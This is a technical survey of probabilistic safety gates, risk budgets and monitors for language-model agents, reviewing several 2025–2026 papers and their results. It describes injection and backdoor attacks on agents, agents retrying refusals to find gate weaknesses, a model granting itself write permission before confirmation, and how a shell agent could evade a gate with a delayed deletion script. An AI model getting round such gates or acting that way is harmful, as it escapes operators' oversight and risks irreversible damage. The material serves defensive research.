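Even a good physical model can be wrong after deployment. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks for this by placing imaginary bets against the certificate. The bets tend to make money if the score rises on average by more than the certificate allows, and the monitor raises an alarm if its wealth grows a hundredfold. If the certificate is valid, the bets cannot make money on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. This suits a robot that slips slightly more often than expected, since the evidence builds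 up over many small steps, but a software agent can delete a database before there is any evidence.

The noise in these systems also doesn't depend on the certificate. A gust of wind is no more likely when the drone is in a state where the proof is weak. But a language model that tries again after each refusal, or an attacker who plants instructions in a file, may find the inputs that the gate handles badly. An error that affects 1% of random inputs could then occur in every run. The worst-case calculation in the previous section covers an agent that searches for such errors, but not an attacker who changes the files or web pages the agent reads.

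## Spending a fixed risk budget across actions, branches and layers

A risk budget requires less than a barrier function, which needs a score for every state the agent might reach. Before the run, the operator fixes the total acceptable risk $\delta$. For each action that could do irreversible harm, the gate deducts an amount from this budget, or refuses the action if too little is left. Actions that cannot do such harm use none of the budget, so a run can contain any number of them.

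### Why the total risk stays within the budget

Number the irreversible actions that the gate allows in order. Let $H_i$ be the event that action $i$ does harm, and let $a_i$ be its charge. The gate sets the charge before the action goes ahead, using the history so far, and the charge must be at least the conditional risk:

$$\Pr[H_i \mid \text{history before action } i]\;\le\; a_i .$$

The charges in a run must also never add up to more than $\delta$. Then

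$$\Pr[H_1\cup H_2\cup\cdots]\;\le\;\sum_i \Pr[H_i]\;=\;\sum_i\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr[H_i\mid\text{history}]\bigr]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i a_i\Bigr]\;\le\;\delta .$$

The first step is the union bound. The second averages the conditional risk over the histories that could precede action $i$. The third replaces each conditional risk with its charge, and the last holds because the charges in each run total at most the budget.

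The union bound holds however the actions depend on each other. The agent can also choose each action based on everything that has happened so far, because the risk charged to that action takes the same history into account.

The remaining budget is a barrier function. If a harmed run scores 1 and an unharmed run scores its remaining budget $b$, then an action with charge $a$ and true risk $p\le a$ leads to an expected score of $p+(1-p)(b-a)$, which is at most $b$. The expected score therefore never rises, so the probability of harm is at most the starting score, $\delta$, for any horizon.

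In the file-system example, the barrier-based gate blocked an agent with write permission from deleting a single file, which carried a 0.1% risk, because the agent could repeat the deletion indefinitely. A gate with a 10% risk budget would allow 100 such deletions. It would also allow the request for write permission, since asking does no harm and the gate subtracts the risk of each later deletion from the budget. But after 100 deletions the agent can delete nothing more, even if all of them went well. The gate can't restore the budget after a successful action, because the agent could then take the same risk indefinitely.

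Long runs with many irreversible actions still use up much of the risk budget, because the risks assigned to each action add up as in the plain union bound. The budget helps when few actions are dangerous, or when their risks differ widely.

### Charging for authority in a tree of agents

Some agents create other agents and give them parts of the task. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) extends the risk budget to the resulting tree of agents with a method called Progressive Risk Vesting. In Wang's example, a coding agent that has to repair a live service creates agents to diagnose the fault and draft a fix, and these may create more. Most work on a disposable copy of the code, but eventually one asks for a password or for permission to deploy its fix.

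A branch stays in a sandbox, where controls outside the agent make the specified harm impossible, until a gate approves a request to act outside it. Wang calls this step activation. The gate first fixes the exact command, its arguments and the requester's identity so that the branch can't change them after approval. It rejects requests that break a hard rule and computes a risk charge for the rest. If the budget covers the charge, the gate deducts it and authorizes one execution. A retry needs a new charge, and requests approved by a human are charged too. If a branch receives a longer-lasting capability, such as a deployment token, the charge has to cover everything the branch might do with it. An agent can pass part of its budget to the agents it creates but can't copy it, so the whole tree shares one $\delta$.

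A stricter system would charge for every branch when an agent creates it. Any plan that fits the budget under that rule also fits under Wang's, because only some branches leave the sandbox. Wang estimated the benefit of charging at activation instead with 200,000 synthetic episodes, without language models. In each, a parent compared several candidates by a noisy quality score and activated the highest-scoring one. With a budget of 5% and a charge of 1% per branch, charging at creation limited the parent to five candidates. Charging at activation removed this limit, and the best number of candidates was 14. The average value of the result, after a small deduction for the computing each candidate used, rose from 0.697 to 0.737.

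This gain follows almost directly from the setup, where extra candidates use little of the risk budget and usually improve the best one. The simulation also assumes that the 1% charge stays correct no matter how many candidates the parent compares. Wang shows elsewhere how this assumption can fail.

### A correct average that selection makes wrong

Suppose half of all branches have no risk and the other half have a risk of $2r$. A monitor that can't tell them apart reports $r$ for each branch, which is correct on average. But the parent sees a sign of which branches are risky. For example, the risky branches may be the ones working on difficult problems, and the parent may activate those because they most need real access. Every activated branch then has a true risk of $2r$, twice the amount deducted from the risk budget.

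With $r=1\%$ and a budget of 5%, the gate would allow five activations. If the branches fail independently, each with a 2% chance of harm, the total chance of harm is $1-0.98^5$, or 9.6%. The error can be much larger if the risk is concentrated in fewer branches. If one branch in 100 is certain to do harm and the rest are harmless, a monitor that reports 1% for every branch is still correct on average, but the risk is 100% if the parent selects the harmful branch.

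The parent can make this kind of selection without being malicious, and in a deep tree it can happen at every level. The budget proof rules this out by requiring the charge for a branch to cover its risk given the full history, including whatever led the parent to choose it. Testing a monitor on a random sample of branches doesn't show that the charge meets this requirement.

### What happens when authority spreads

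Wang also analyses trees without a budget. Suppose each agent with real authority does harm with probability $p$ and passes authority to a random number $K$ of the agents it creates, all independently. A tree is harmless if its first agent does no harm and every subtree below it is harmless. The probability $h$ of no harm therefore satisfies

$$h=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[h^K].$$

The solution depends mainly on the average number of authorized children, $\mathcal{R}=\mathbb{E}[K]$. For small $p$, the total risk is about $p/(1-\mathcal{R})$ if $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1, and about $\sqrt{2p/\mathbb{E}[K(K-1)]}$ if $\mathcal{R}$ is exactly 1. If $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, the tree may grow forever, in which case harm is certain to occur eventually. The total risk therefore can't fall below the probability of endless growth, however small $p$ is.

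| Average authorized children | Total risk when $p=0.5\%$ | As $p$ approaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | Falls in proportion to $p$ |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | Falls in proportion to $\sqrt{p}$ |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | Stays above 51.10% |

These figures are calculations for one type of random tree, and Wang says the synthetic studies do not estimate the safety of deployed agents. Real trees are finite, which removes the floor of 51.10%, and their agents may share a model or tool that makes many of them fail together. The calculation still suggests that limiting authority matters more than limiting the number of agents. An agent can create three helpers on average and keep $\mathcal{R}$ below 1 if fewer than a third of them receive authority.

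A budget bounds the risk in all three cases. With a charge of 0.5% per authorization and a budget of 5%, the gate stops after ten authorizations, so the risk is at most 5% even at $\mathcal{R}=1.4$. At that value, the budget will run out much more often, leaving the task unfinished.

An operator could instead cap the average spending over many runs. Wang uses this kind of cap to divide a budget between roles such as planning and deployment. The proof still holds because its last step only requires the expected total charge to be at most $\delta$, but a single run can then spend far more than $\delta$.

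### A budget measured in points

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a budget gate for language model agents and tests it on three benchmarks. Each run has a budget of 20 points. A hand-written formula scores each tool call by its apparent danger. For example, a low-risk read scores 0.4, and an irreversible call in the most dangerous class scores at least 26.4. The gate combines this score with a rating from another language model, gpt-5-mini.

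Before each step, the agent's own model generates 200 possible outputs for the proposed action, and the gate estimates how many points of the risk budget each would use. It then averages the worst 5%, with slightly more weight on the very worst. If that average exceeds the points left, the gate rejects the action and the agent tries another. After about three failed retries, the run ends with a fixed safe reply. If the step goes ahead, the gate deducts the points used by the actual output.

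The table shows how often attacks succeeded. A direct injection puts the attacker's instructions in the prompt, an indirect injection hides them in material that a tool returns, and a backdoor attack uses a planted trigger.

| Benchmark and attack | Model | No defence | With the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, direct injection | Average of four | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Agent Security Bench, indirect injection | Average of four | 48.6% | 29.7% |
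| Agent Security Bench, backdoor | Average of four | 85.2% | 35.2% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 1.4% |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, and on AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed more. Runs with the gate used 2.3 times as much compute. Both the budget and the focus on the worst outcomes seem to matter. Direct injections succeeded 85.5% of the time on average without the budget, and 78.9% with a plain average in place of the worst 5%. Both rates are slightly higher than with no defence.

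Pan and colleagues also report a false negative rate of 3.9% and a false positive rate of 36.7% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. These match the attack success rate and the share of tasks the agent failed, so they don't measure how accurately the gate judges single steps. By the same measure, the undefended agent has a false positive rate of 43.3%, although it blocks nothing.

The results are encouraging for defence against known attacks, but the method doesn't meet the condition in the budget proof. Points are not probabilities, so 20 points doesn't correspond to any particular $\delta$. The samples show what the agent's model might write, which may reveal little about how a database or a script will respond. They also miss rare outcomes. An outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 has an 82% chance of appearing in none of the 200 samples.

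Deducting the actual loss from the budget would be a problem even if the estimates were perfect. Suppose an action loses 0.4 points 99% of the time and 40 points otherwise. The worst 5% of outcomes lose about 8 points on average, so the gate allows the action at the start of the run. After a 0.4-point loss, the gate deducts only that amount, and the agent can try again. It can do this about 30 times before the remaining budget falls below 8 points, and the chance of a 40-point loss over those attempts is about 26%. A probability budget would deduct 1% for every attempt, whatever the result.

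### Dividing the risk between layers

An operator can also divide the acceptable risk between different kinds of check. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers, each with an assume-guarantee contract under which the layer's guarantee holds with at least a given probability if an assumption about its inputs holds. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents and bring water if needed. The user layer compares the plan with the caregiver's request and the home's rules, and rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The operational layer checks whether the robot may act under current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls the movement itself, for instance by limiting the arm's force or stopping when a resident steps into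 the corridor.

In the example, the layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Adding up the failures gives a total risk of at most 5% + 10% + 8% = 23%, which is the union bound. The chain rule instead multiplies the probability that each layer succeeds given that the earlier ones did:

$$\Pr[\text{safe}]=p_U\cdot p_{O\mid U}\cdot p_{F\mid O,U}.$$

If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the conditional probabilities are higher than the separate ones. With assumed values of 0.94 and 0.96, the probability of safety is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, a risk of 14.3%.

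The paper also offers an intermediate bound that subtracts the overlap between every pair of failures. Li's three-stage example exposed the error in this approach, which is that subtracting all the overlaps can understate the risk. In that example, the bound gives a minimum safety of 0.830, but the exact formula gives 0.826 for the same inputs. Subtracting only two of the three overlaps gives a valid minimum of 0.810.

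The chain-rule figure of 0.857 should also be exact, but it differs from 0.826 because the inputs are inconsistent. The exact formula assumes that the first two layers fail together 2% of the time, which would make $p_{O\mid U}$ 0.916 instead of 0.94. Bensalem and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative and the bounds as a target for certification, not certificates ready for use.

Their main claim is that no single layer can be enough, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. The request and the rules are known before the run, the condition of the building only when the robot observes it, and the movement only while it happens. This is a good argument against approving a plan once and then letting the agent carry it out unchecked.

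The argument is much weaker against a single gate that runs before every action with access to the request, the current state and the history. That gate could perform all three checks. But under the paper's main proposition, such a gate "implicitly" reconstructs the three layers, so it doesn't count as a counterexample. The paper also explicitly does not claim that single-layer certification is logically impossible. This leaves only a requirement to check different things at different times, which one component can meet.

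The remaining argument for separate layers is that auditors can measure each one's failure rate. These measurements are useful when a supplier replaces one layer, but a bound on total risk doesn't require them. An operator can run the complete system many times and count the harmful runs, as Li did with two stages. The third layer is also mainly about physical motion, and a check on force or speed has no obvious equivalent for an agent that deletes files.

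### Contracts and the drift theorem

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a contract for a software agent has hard constraints, which the agent must never break, and soft constraints, which it may break if it recovers within $k$ steps. An agent satisfies the contract if, with probability at least $p$, it keeps every hard constraint for the whole session, and with probability at least $p$, it repairs every serious soft violation in time. Here $k$ is only the time allowed for recovery, although Bensalem and colleagues, citing this framework, describe it as the length of the period covered. The hard-constraint condition therefore bounds the probability of any hard violation over the whole run by $\delta=1-p$.

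The paper's main theorem is about something else. It concerns a drift score $D$ between 0 and 1, which combines the share of constraints the agent is breaking with how far its mix of actions has moved from a reference session. Bhardwaj assumes that the score follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a quantity that random noise disturbs and a restoring force pulls back:

$$dD=(\alpha-\gamma D)\,dt+\sigma\,dW .$$

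Here $\alpha$ is the natural rate of drift, $\gamma$ the strength of correction, and $\sigma\,dW$ the noise. In the long run, $D$ averages $\alpha/\gamma$. At any one moment, the probability that $D$ exceeds this average by more than $\eta$ is at most $e^{-\gamma\eta^2/\sigma^2}$.

This doesn't bound the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The guarantee applies to one moment at a time, and a process of this kind will exceed any fixed level if it runs long enough. The score also responds weakly to a single disaster. With 20 equally weighted constraints, an agent that deletes a production database may break one, which raises the compliance part of the score by only 0.05. The score can't exceed 1, so the result Bhardwaj highlights, that the average drift stays below 1 if $\gamma$ is greater than $\alpha$, adds little.

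The experiments covered 1,980 sessions with seven models. Hard-constraint compliance was between 88% and 100%, and drift stayed below 0.27. Those figures may be acceptable for tone or formatting, but 88% compliance would be far too low for a constraint like "don't delete the backups". In one of Bhardwaj's examples, an agent that complies 99% of the time at each step has a 37% chance of a clean run over 100 steps, and recovering from 95% of violations raises the chance of an acceptable run to at least 95%. Recovery doesn't help when a violation is irreversible, because the recovery rate is then zero.

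Bhardwaj combines several agents by multiplying their success probabilities, which requires their failures to be independent in a certain sense. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Giving the second agent a different model reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing that model from a different company made no clear further difference.

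As with Li's two stages, such overlap doesn't invalidate the bound if every agent must succeed, but it is dangerous when one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. If each failed on 10% of tasks with the same 90% overlap, both would fail on about 9.5% of tasks, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. An operator who multiplied the error rates of an agent and its reviewer would then deduct only about a tenth of the real risk from the budget.

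Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculate a minimum success rate without assuming that stages succeed or fail independently. They measure how often groups of stages succeed together, then use a linear program to find the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. For a four-stage system, measurements of single stages and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6%. Adding groups of three raised this to 41.2%. These guarantees hold if the tasks are independent of each other and resemble later use, but they are much too weak for a safety budget of 1%.

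### What it takes to justify a charge

None of these methods provides the risk of a single action. Wang's theorem takes valid charges as inputs, and Wang notes that a learned monitor's score is not a valid charge by itself. Bensalem and colleagues say that none of the probabilities in their formula can be derived analytically for language model agents, and that they must be measured again for each new model.

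Errors in the charges carry over to the total risk. If the true risks are up to twice the charges, the total risk can be twice the budget. In the care-home example, lowering $p_{O\mid U}$ by four percentage points adds about 3.6 points to the total risk.

A risk budget of 1% covers 100 actions only if the average risk assigned to each is at most one in 10,000. Establishing a risk that low with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 attempts with no harm for each type of action. Those attempts also have to resemble the requests that agents actually send to the gate, including any that an attacker has influenced.

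## Bounds for language model agents learned from their logs

A risk budget requires a reliable estimate of the risk of every dangerous action, and a worst-case calculation requires the environment's transition probabilities. Most operators have neither, but they have logs, because agent software usually records each action and its result. Baheri and Wei use these logs to bound the risk of a whole run for every agent that might be used behind a gate. They estimate how the environment responds to actions without estimating how an agent chooses them.

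### What has to be true

The method first reduces the history to an abstract state of a few yes-or-no facts and sorts tool calls into a fixed list of action types. The bound then rests on four assumptions:

1. The Markov property holds, so only the current facts and the action affect the odds of what comes next.
2. Unsafe states are final.
3. The agent can halt from any state that isn't already unsafe, and halting is safe.
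4. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent chose it.

The first is the hardest to justify. Baheri and Wei test it on their logs and calculate the effect of a small violation. The fourth rules out environments that adapt to the agent's identity, such as a website that serves different pages to different models.

The theorem also requires a list of the possible results of each action in each state, though not their probabilities. For example, a request for write permission might be approved or refused. The bound still holds if the list includes results that can't happen, though it becomes looser, but omitting a possible result invalidates it. This is in effect a fifth assumption, and it is hard to meet because an engineer has to know in advance every way a tool call could change the recorded facts.

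### From logs to a worst case

The natural estimate of a transition probability is how often each result followed the action in the logs. But earlier results affect which actions the agent takes later, which can bias the estimate. For example, if the logged agent deletes files until something goes wrong and then stops, the share of failures in its logs depends on when it stopped.

Baheri and Wei avoid this by fixing a number of observations $n$ for each pair of state and action before looking at the logs. They use exactly the first $n$ and discard the rest. The true probabilities then probably lie within a certain distance of the observed frequencies:

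$$e=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^{k}-2)\,R}{c}} .$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible results, $R$ is the number of pairs with uncertain results, and $c$ is the accepted chance that the logs are unrepresentative. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and observed probabilities. Since any probability added to one result has to come from another, at most $e/2$ can move from safe results to dangerous ones.

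The backward recursion for the worst agent a gate admits can now allow for this uncertainty. If $C(s,a)$ is the set of probabilities that the logs leave open, the bound is

$$\bar w_k(s)=\max_{a\in G(s)}\;\max_{q\in C(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar w_{k-1}(s')$$

in states where the run is still going, 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a halt. At each step, the calculation picks the most dangerous permitted action and then moves as much probability as the logs allow towards its riskiest results.

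In the earlier file-system example, a reviewer grants half of all requests for write permission, and each folder deletion has a 2% risk of harm. The true worst-case risk over any number of steps is 2.0%. Suppose an operator doesn't know these two probabilities but has 4,000 observations of each action, with frequencies that happen to match them. With $c=0.05$, $e$ is 0.047, so the probability of approval could be as high as 52.3% and that of harm as high as 4.3%. The certified risk is 4.5%. With 400,000 observations of each action, the certified risk falls to 2.2%.

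With probability at least $1-c$ over the logs, the theorem's bound $\bar w_k(s)$ is at least the true risk for every state, every number of steps up to $T$ and every agent behind the gate. This holds because, if all the sets $C(s,a)$ contain the true probabilities, each round of the recursion gives a figure at least as high as the true worst case. The confidence of $1-c$ applies to the logs as a whole. With $c=0.05$, there is up to a 5% chance of collecting logs that give a wrong bound, which then stays wrong however many times the agent runs. The 5% is not the share of runs in which the bound fails.

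An operator can also use the same logs to design the gate and to certify it, because whether the sets contain the true probabilities depends only on the logs. If the sets do contain them, the bound holds for every gate at once.

### Actions missing from the logs

If the logs contain fewer than $n$ observations of an action in some state, the method ignores those observations and allows any probabilities over the listed results. If harm is on the list, it is certain in the worst case, so the gate will usually have to block the action wherever a run could reach that state. An unfamiliar action can still go ahead if all its listed results are harmless.

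The logs therefore don't need to contain any accidents, which spares operators from collecting thousands of examples of failures such as deleted databases. But much of the safety then comes from the handwritten list of results.

The radius formula gives loose bounds when harm is rare. If an action could do harm but did none in 4,000 observations, the formula in the example above still allows a 2.3% risk, and ten such actions in a run would give a bound of about 21%. Keeping the total for those ten below 1% would take about 2.2 million observations of the action. Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for estimating a single probability, give an upper bound of about 0.1% after 4,000 harmless observations, so a similar guarantee would take only about 4,400 observations. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses these intervals,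 but with samples from a simulator instead of ordinary logs, according to Baheri and Wei's comparison of related methods.

### Choosing what to forbid

A gate that permits only halting would meet any risk ceiling. Baheri and Wei look for one that forbids as little as possible, using a greedy procedure:

1. Start by permitting every action in every state, and calculate the worst-case bound.
2. If the bound is above the ceiling, list the actions that the worst agent would take in the states it could visit.
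3. Calculate how much the bound would fall if the gate forbade each of these actions in that one state.
4. If any single removal would meet the ceiling, choose among those. Otherwise choose the removal that reduces risk most for the usefulness it costs, preferring removals that leave the goal reachable.
5. Recalculate the bound and repeat until it meets the ceiling.

Usefulness here means how often a reference agent pursuing the goal takes that action in that state. If the procedure minimized the number of forbidden actions instead, it would often trap the agent at the start, because that makes the run safe with the fewest prohibitions. With the usefulness weights, it tends to forbid the last step into danger. The procedure always ends with a certified gate, but not necessarily the least restrictive one.

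### A grid with a known answer

Baheri and Wei compared the bound with the true risk on a seven-by-seven grid. The nine central cells were unsafe, and the start and the goal were in opposite corners. Moves slipped with probability 0.16, runs lasted 16 steps, and the ceiling on risk was 10%. Without a gate, the worst agent was almost certain to reach an unsafe cell.

The procedure used 12,000 logged runs to build a gate with a certified risk of 7.2%. The gate's true worst-case risk was 0.9%. An agent programmed to cause as much harm as the gate allowed reached an unsafe cell in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. A competent agent and a random one both had recorded rates of zero.

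The bound for this gate fell from 18.9% with 3,000 logged runs to 2.3% with 120,000. The gate forbade 50.5% of all available pairs of state and action, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if the method could have used every observation instead of discarding surplus ones.

Measuring how often the method produces a wrong bound requires more than one set of logs, so Baheri and Wei drew 100 independent sets at each of two sizes and built a new gate from each set.

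| Logged runs per set | Average certified risk | Average true worst case | Sets within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% | 100 of 100 |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% | 100 of 100 |

The true risk was higher with more data because the tighter estimates led the gate to permit more. All 200 bounds were correct, though the method guarantees only 95% confidence. They were also very conservative, at about nine times the true risk for the larger sets and 38 times for the smaller ones.

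### Five gates for a file system

The file-system sandbox is closer to the intended use. The agent has five tools and a halt action, and its task is to make an authorized change in a production directory after getting confirmation. It can cause harm through early write access, or by deleting something outside production and then using the send tool.

Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never took either route, and built five gates from these logs with a risk ceiling of 5%. The table gives averages over 200 repetitions.

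| Gate | Certified risk | Risk with a hostile agent | Share of actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids actions seen fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's worst case | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent succeeded 99% of the time with each of the five gates, so the differences between them appeared only when the agent changed. The first gate assigned zero probability to hazards missing from the logs, and a hostile agent tested with it did harm on every repetition. The second gate's bound was correct but covered only the scripted agent, which never went near the danger.

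The worst-case gate forbade four of 96 state-action pairs. Its certified risk of zero suggests that forbidding them removed every listed path to harm. If so, the list of possible results mattered much more here than the estimated probabilities, and the sandbox barely tests whether the method works when some risk cannot be eliminated.

### Seven agents behind the same gate

Baheri and Wei then put language models behind a gate built from the scripted agent's logs, without refitting the gate. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each tested with and without randomness in its output (temperatures of 1 and 0). Including the scripted agent, there were seven controllers, and each ran 150 times. As in the ungated test described earlier, each run had a 30% chance of containing the hidden attack.

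The rate of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7% without the gate, and none of the 1,050 runs with the gate was unsafe. The table covers the five controllers that Baheri and Wei report in detail.

| Agent | Unsafe without gate | Unsafe with gate | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
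| 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The gate made the 3B model succeed much more often. Without the gate, this model usually gave itself write permission before it had confirmation. When the gate blocked that call and the harness prompted the model again, it often got the confirmation it had skipped. Halting the run at the first refusal would have been just as safe, but the model would have had no chance to correct its mistake. Retrying didn't help the 1.5B model, which always started with the same forbidden call and never completed the task.

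At temperature 0, the 7B model proposed 39 forbidden actions, all of them deletions that the attacker had requested. The gate blocked them without changing the model's success rate.

Zero unsafe outcomes in 150 runs puts an agent's risk below 2% with 95% confidence, and pooling the runs puts the average risk below 0.29%. Both figures include many runs without an attack. For the 7B model at temperature 0, only 39 runs were attacked, so the test alone can't rule out a risk of about 7% under attack. The certificate is stronger evidence if its assumptions hold, because it covers the worst possible agent.

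In this very small setting, each model replied with the name of one tool, and runs ended after ten steps. The models were also far weaker than current ones. An agent with a real shell could write a script in an unprotected directory and have it delete production data later. None of the four facts would show the danger in time to prevent the deletion. The certificate remains valid if the model is replaced, but not if the agent is given a new tool, broader permissions or a different file system.

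### Why a gate has to refuse some safe agents

A gate that covers every agent has to block some agents that would have stayed within the risk ceiling. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove this even when all the transition probabilities are known. In their example, the ceiling is 50%. Half of all runs go to each of two states, and each state offers a harmless action and one certain to do harm.

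An agent that does harm only in the first state has an acceptable total risk of 50%, as does an agent that does harm only in the second. To admit both agents unchanged, a gate has to permit both harmful actions. But then it also admits an agent that takes whichever harmful action is available, with a risk of 100%. The gate checks only the current run, which doesn't show what the agent would have done in the other state.

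Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' gate does admit exactly the safe agents for a given set of possible transition probabilities, but it requires the agent to declare, before each action, how it will divide its remaining risk budget between the possible next states. The gate permits the action if the worst-case average of the new budgets doesn't exceed the current one. In Heck and colleagues' example, an agent with a budget of 50% can assign 100% to either state and nothing to the other, but it can't assign 100% to both. A language model doesn't normally declare such a plan, although the harness could impose one.

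Baheri and Wei use a simpler gate, with a fixed list of permitted actions for each state. This is easy to deploy but can't account for how much risk a run has already accumulated. Heck and colleagues suggest starting with a strict gate and gradually permitting more of the behaviour found in logs, while always keeping the worst case below the ceiling. In their experiments these gates were safe and much less restrictive, but they could need many logged histories.

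Heck and colleagues also criticize a common type of gate that blocks an action only if the action raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor. Such a gate does not bound the risk of the whole run. With a factor of two, six permitted actions in a row could each double the lowest achievable risk, raising it from 1% to 64%.

### Learning how one agent behaves

A bound for one agent can be much tighter, because it doesn't have to allow for everything another agent might do. The four-state table models a single agent.

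*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists ProbGuard among the tools that learn such models from agents' logs. ProbGuard describes each situation by a few facts and counts how often one situation follows another. The resulting Markov chain combines the agent's choices with the environment's responses. During a run, ProbGuard looks up the probability of staying safe from the current situation and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

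One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Turning on the stove and leaving the room are harmless on their own. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard intervenes if the robot plans to leave and the predicted probability of staying safe is 0.86. It can stop the run or add a warning to the model's prompt, which might lead the robot to turn off the stove first.

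Tests in a household simulator used GPT-4o mini as the agent and 30 logged runs per task to learn each chain.

| Intervention | Safety threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

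Stopping runs at the strictest threshold, 0.9, eliminated 93.6% of unsafe outcomes but kept only 17.5% of the original task completion. Warning the model eliminated 65.4% of unsafe outcomes and kept 80.4% of task completion. Without monitoring, the unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so apparently every run either finished safely or ended in harm. If so, stopping at 0.9 prevented about 38 unsafe runs in every 100 but also cut off about 49 that would have finished safely.

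ProbGuard showed a similar trade-off in a driving simulator, where the controller wasn't a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms. Its longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that setting it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario tested.

If the learned chain were exact, stopping would bound the risk of the whole run. A run that starts with a predicted risk of at most 10% would have at most that risk without monitoring, and stopping it early could only lower the risk, provided that stopping is harmless. But 30 runs are far too few to establish the chain's accuracy. For the household tasks, estimating the safety probability to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs, and an error of that size would equal the risk that the 0.9 threshold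 permits.

Even a perfectly accurate chain would describe only the agent that produced the logs. If another model leaves the kitchen twice as often, the chain's predictions are wrong for that model, even though the kitchen is the same. Warnings cause a milder version of this problem because the logged agent never received them and may behave differently when it does. The bound for stopped runs therefore doesn't carry over to runs in which the agent is warned.

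*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) offers some evidence that logs from one model can be useful for another. It uses logs to reconstruct diagrams of which steps can follow which, and on one benchmark a single diagram perfectly fitted the runs of four chat models. The tools, tasks and prompts seemed to shape the diagram more than the model did. But two agents can follow the same diagram and take its dangerous branch at very different rates. In Baheri and Wei's sandbox, the share of unsafe runs without a gate varied from zero to 84.7%, even though the tools and task stayed the same.

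*Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds checks on whether a chain fits the agent it models. Its method, TraceToChain, groups similar steps into states, tests whether knowing the previous state improves predictions, and compares the fitted chain with runs not used to fit it. On seven controlled sets of runs, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. That error is small enough for planning how many steps to allow an agent, but too large for certifying a 1% risk of harm. The method has not yet been validated on raw logs from standard agent benchmarks.

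### When both the agent and the environment are known

Statistical uncertainty disappears if the environment's probabilities are known and the agent always gives the same answer in the same state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) calculates exact risks for this case. Its program describes the current state to the language model in a prompt, reads the chosen action, and adds every possible next state to a Markov chain. It repeats this until it finds no new states, then passes the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker.

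The experiments used five small open models and three simple games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice and has to avoid the holes. In another game, a taxi must not run out of fuel, and in the third, a trader must not go bankrupt. The baseline is a small neural network trained on each game by trial and error.

| Model | Falls into the water | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
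|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 98% | 0% | No result in five hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 100% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Trained baseline | 18% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are exact but need interpretation. Mistral never fell into the water, but its choices could lead to only four positions on the ice. The goal is at least six moves from the start, so Mistral could never reach it. In the taxi game, DeepSeek-R1 could reach only six states. It gave two invalid answers, which the program replaced with a default action, so its perfect score may partly reflect that default.

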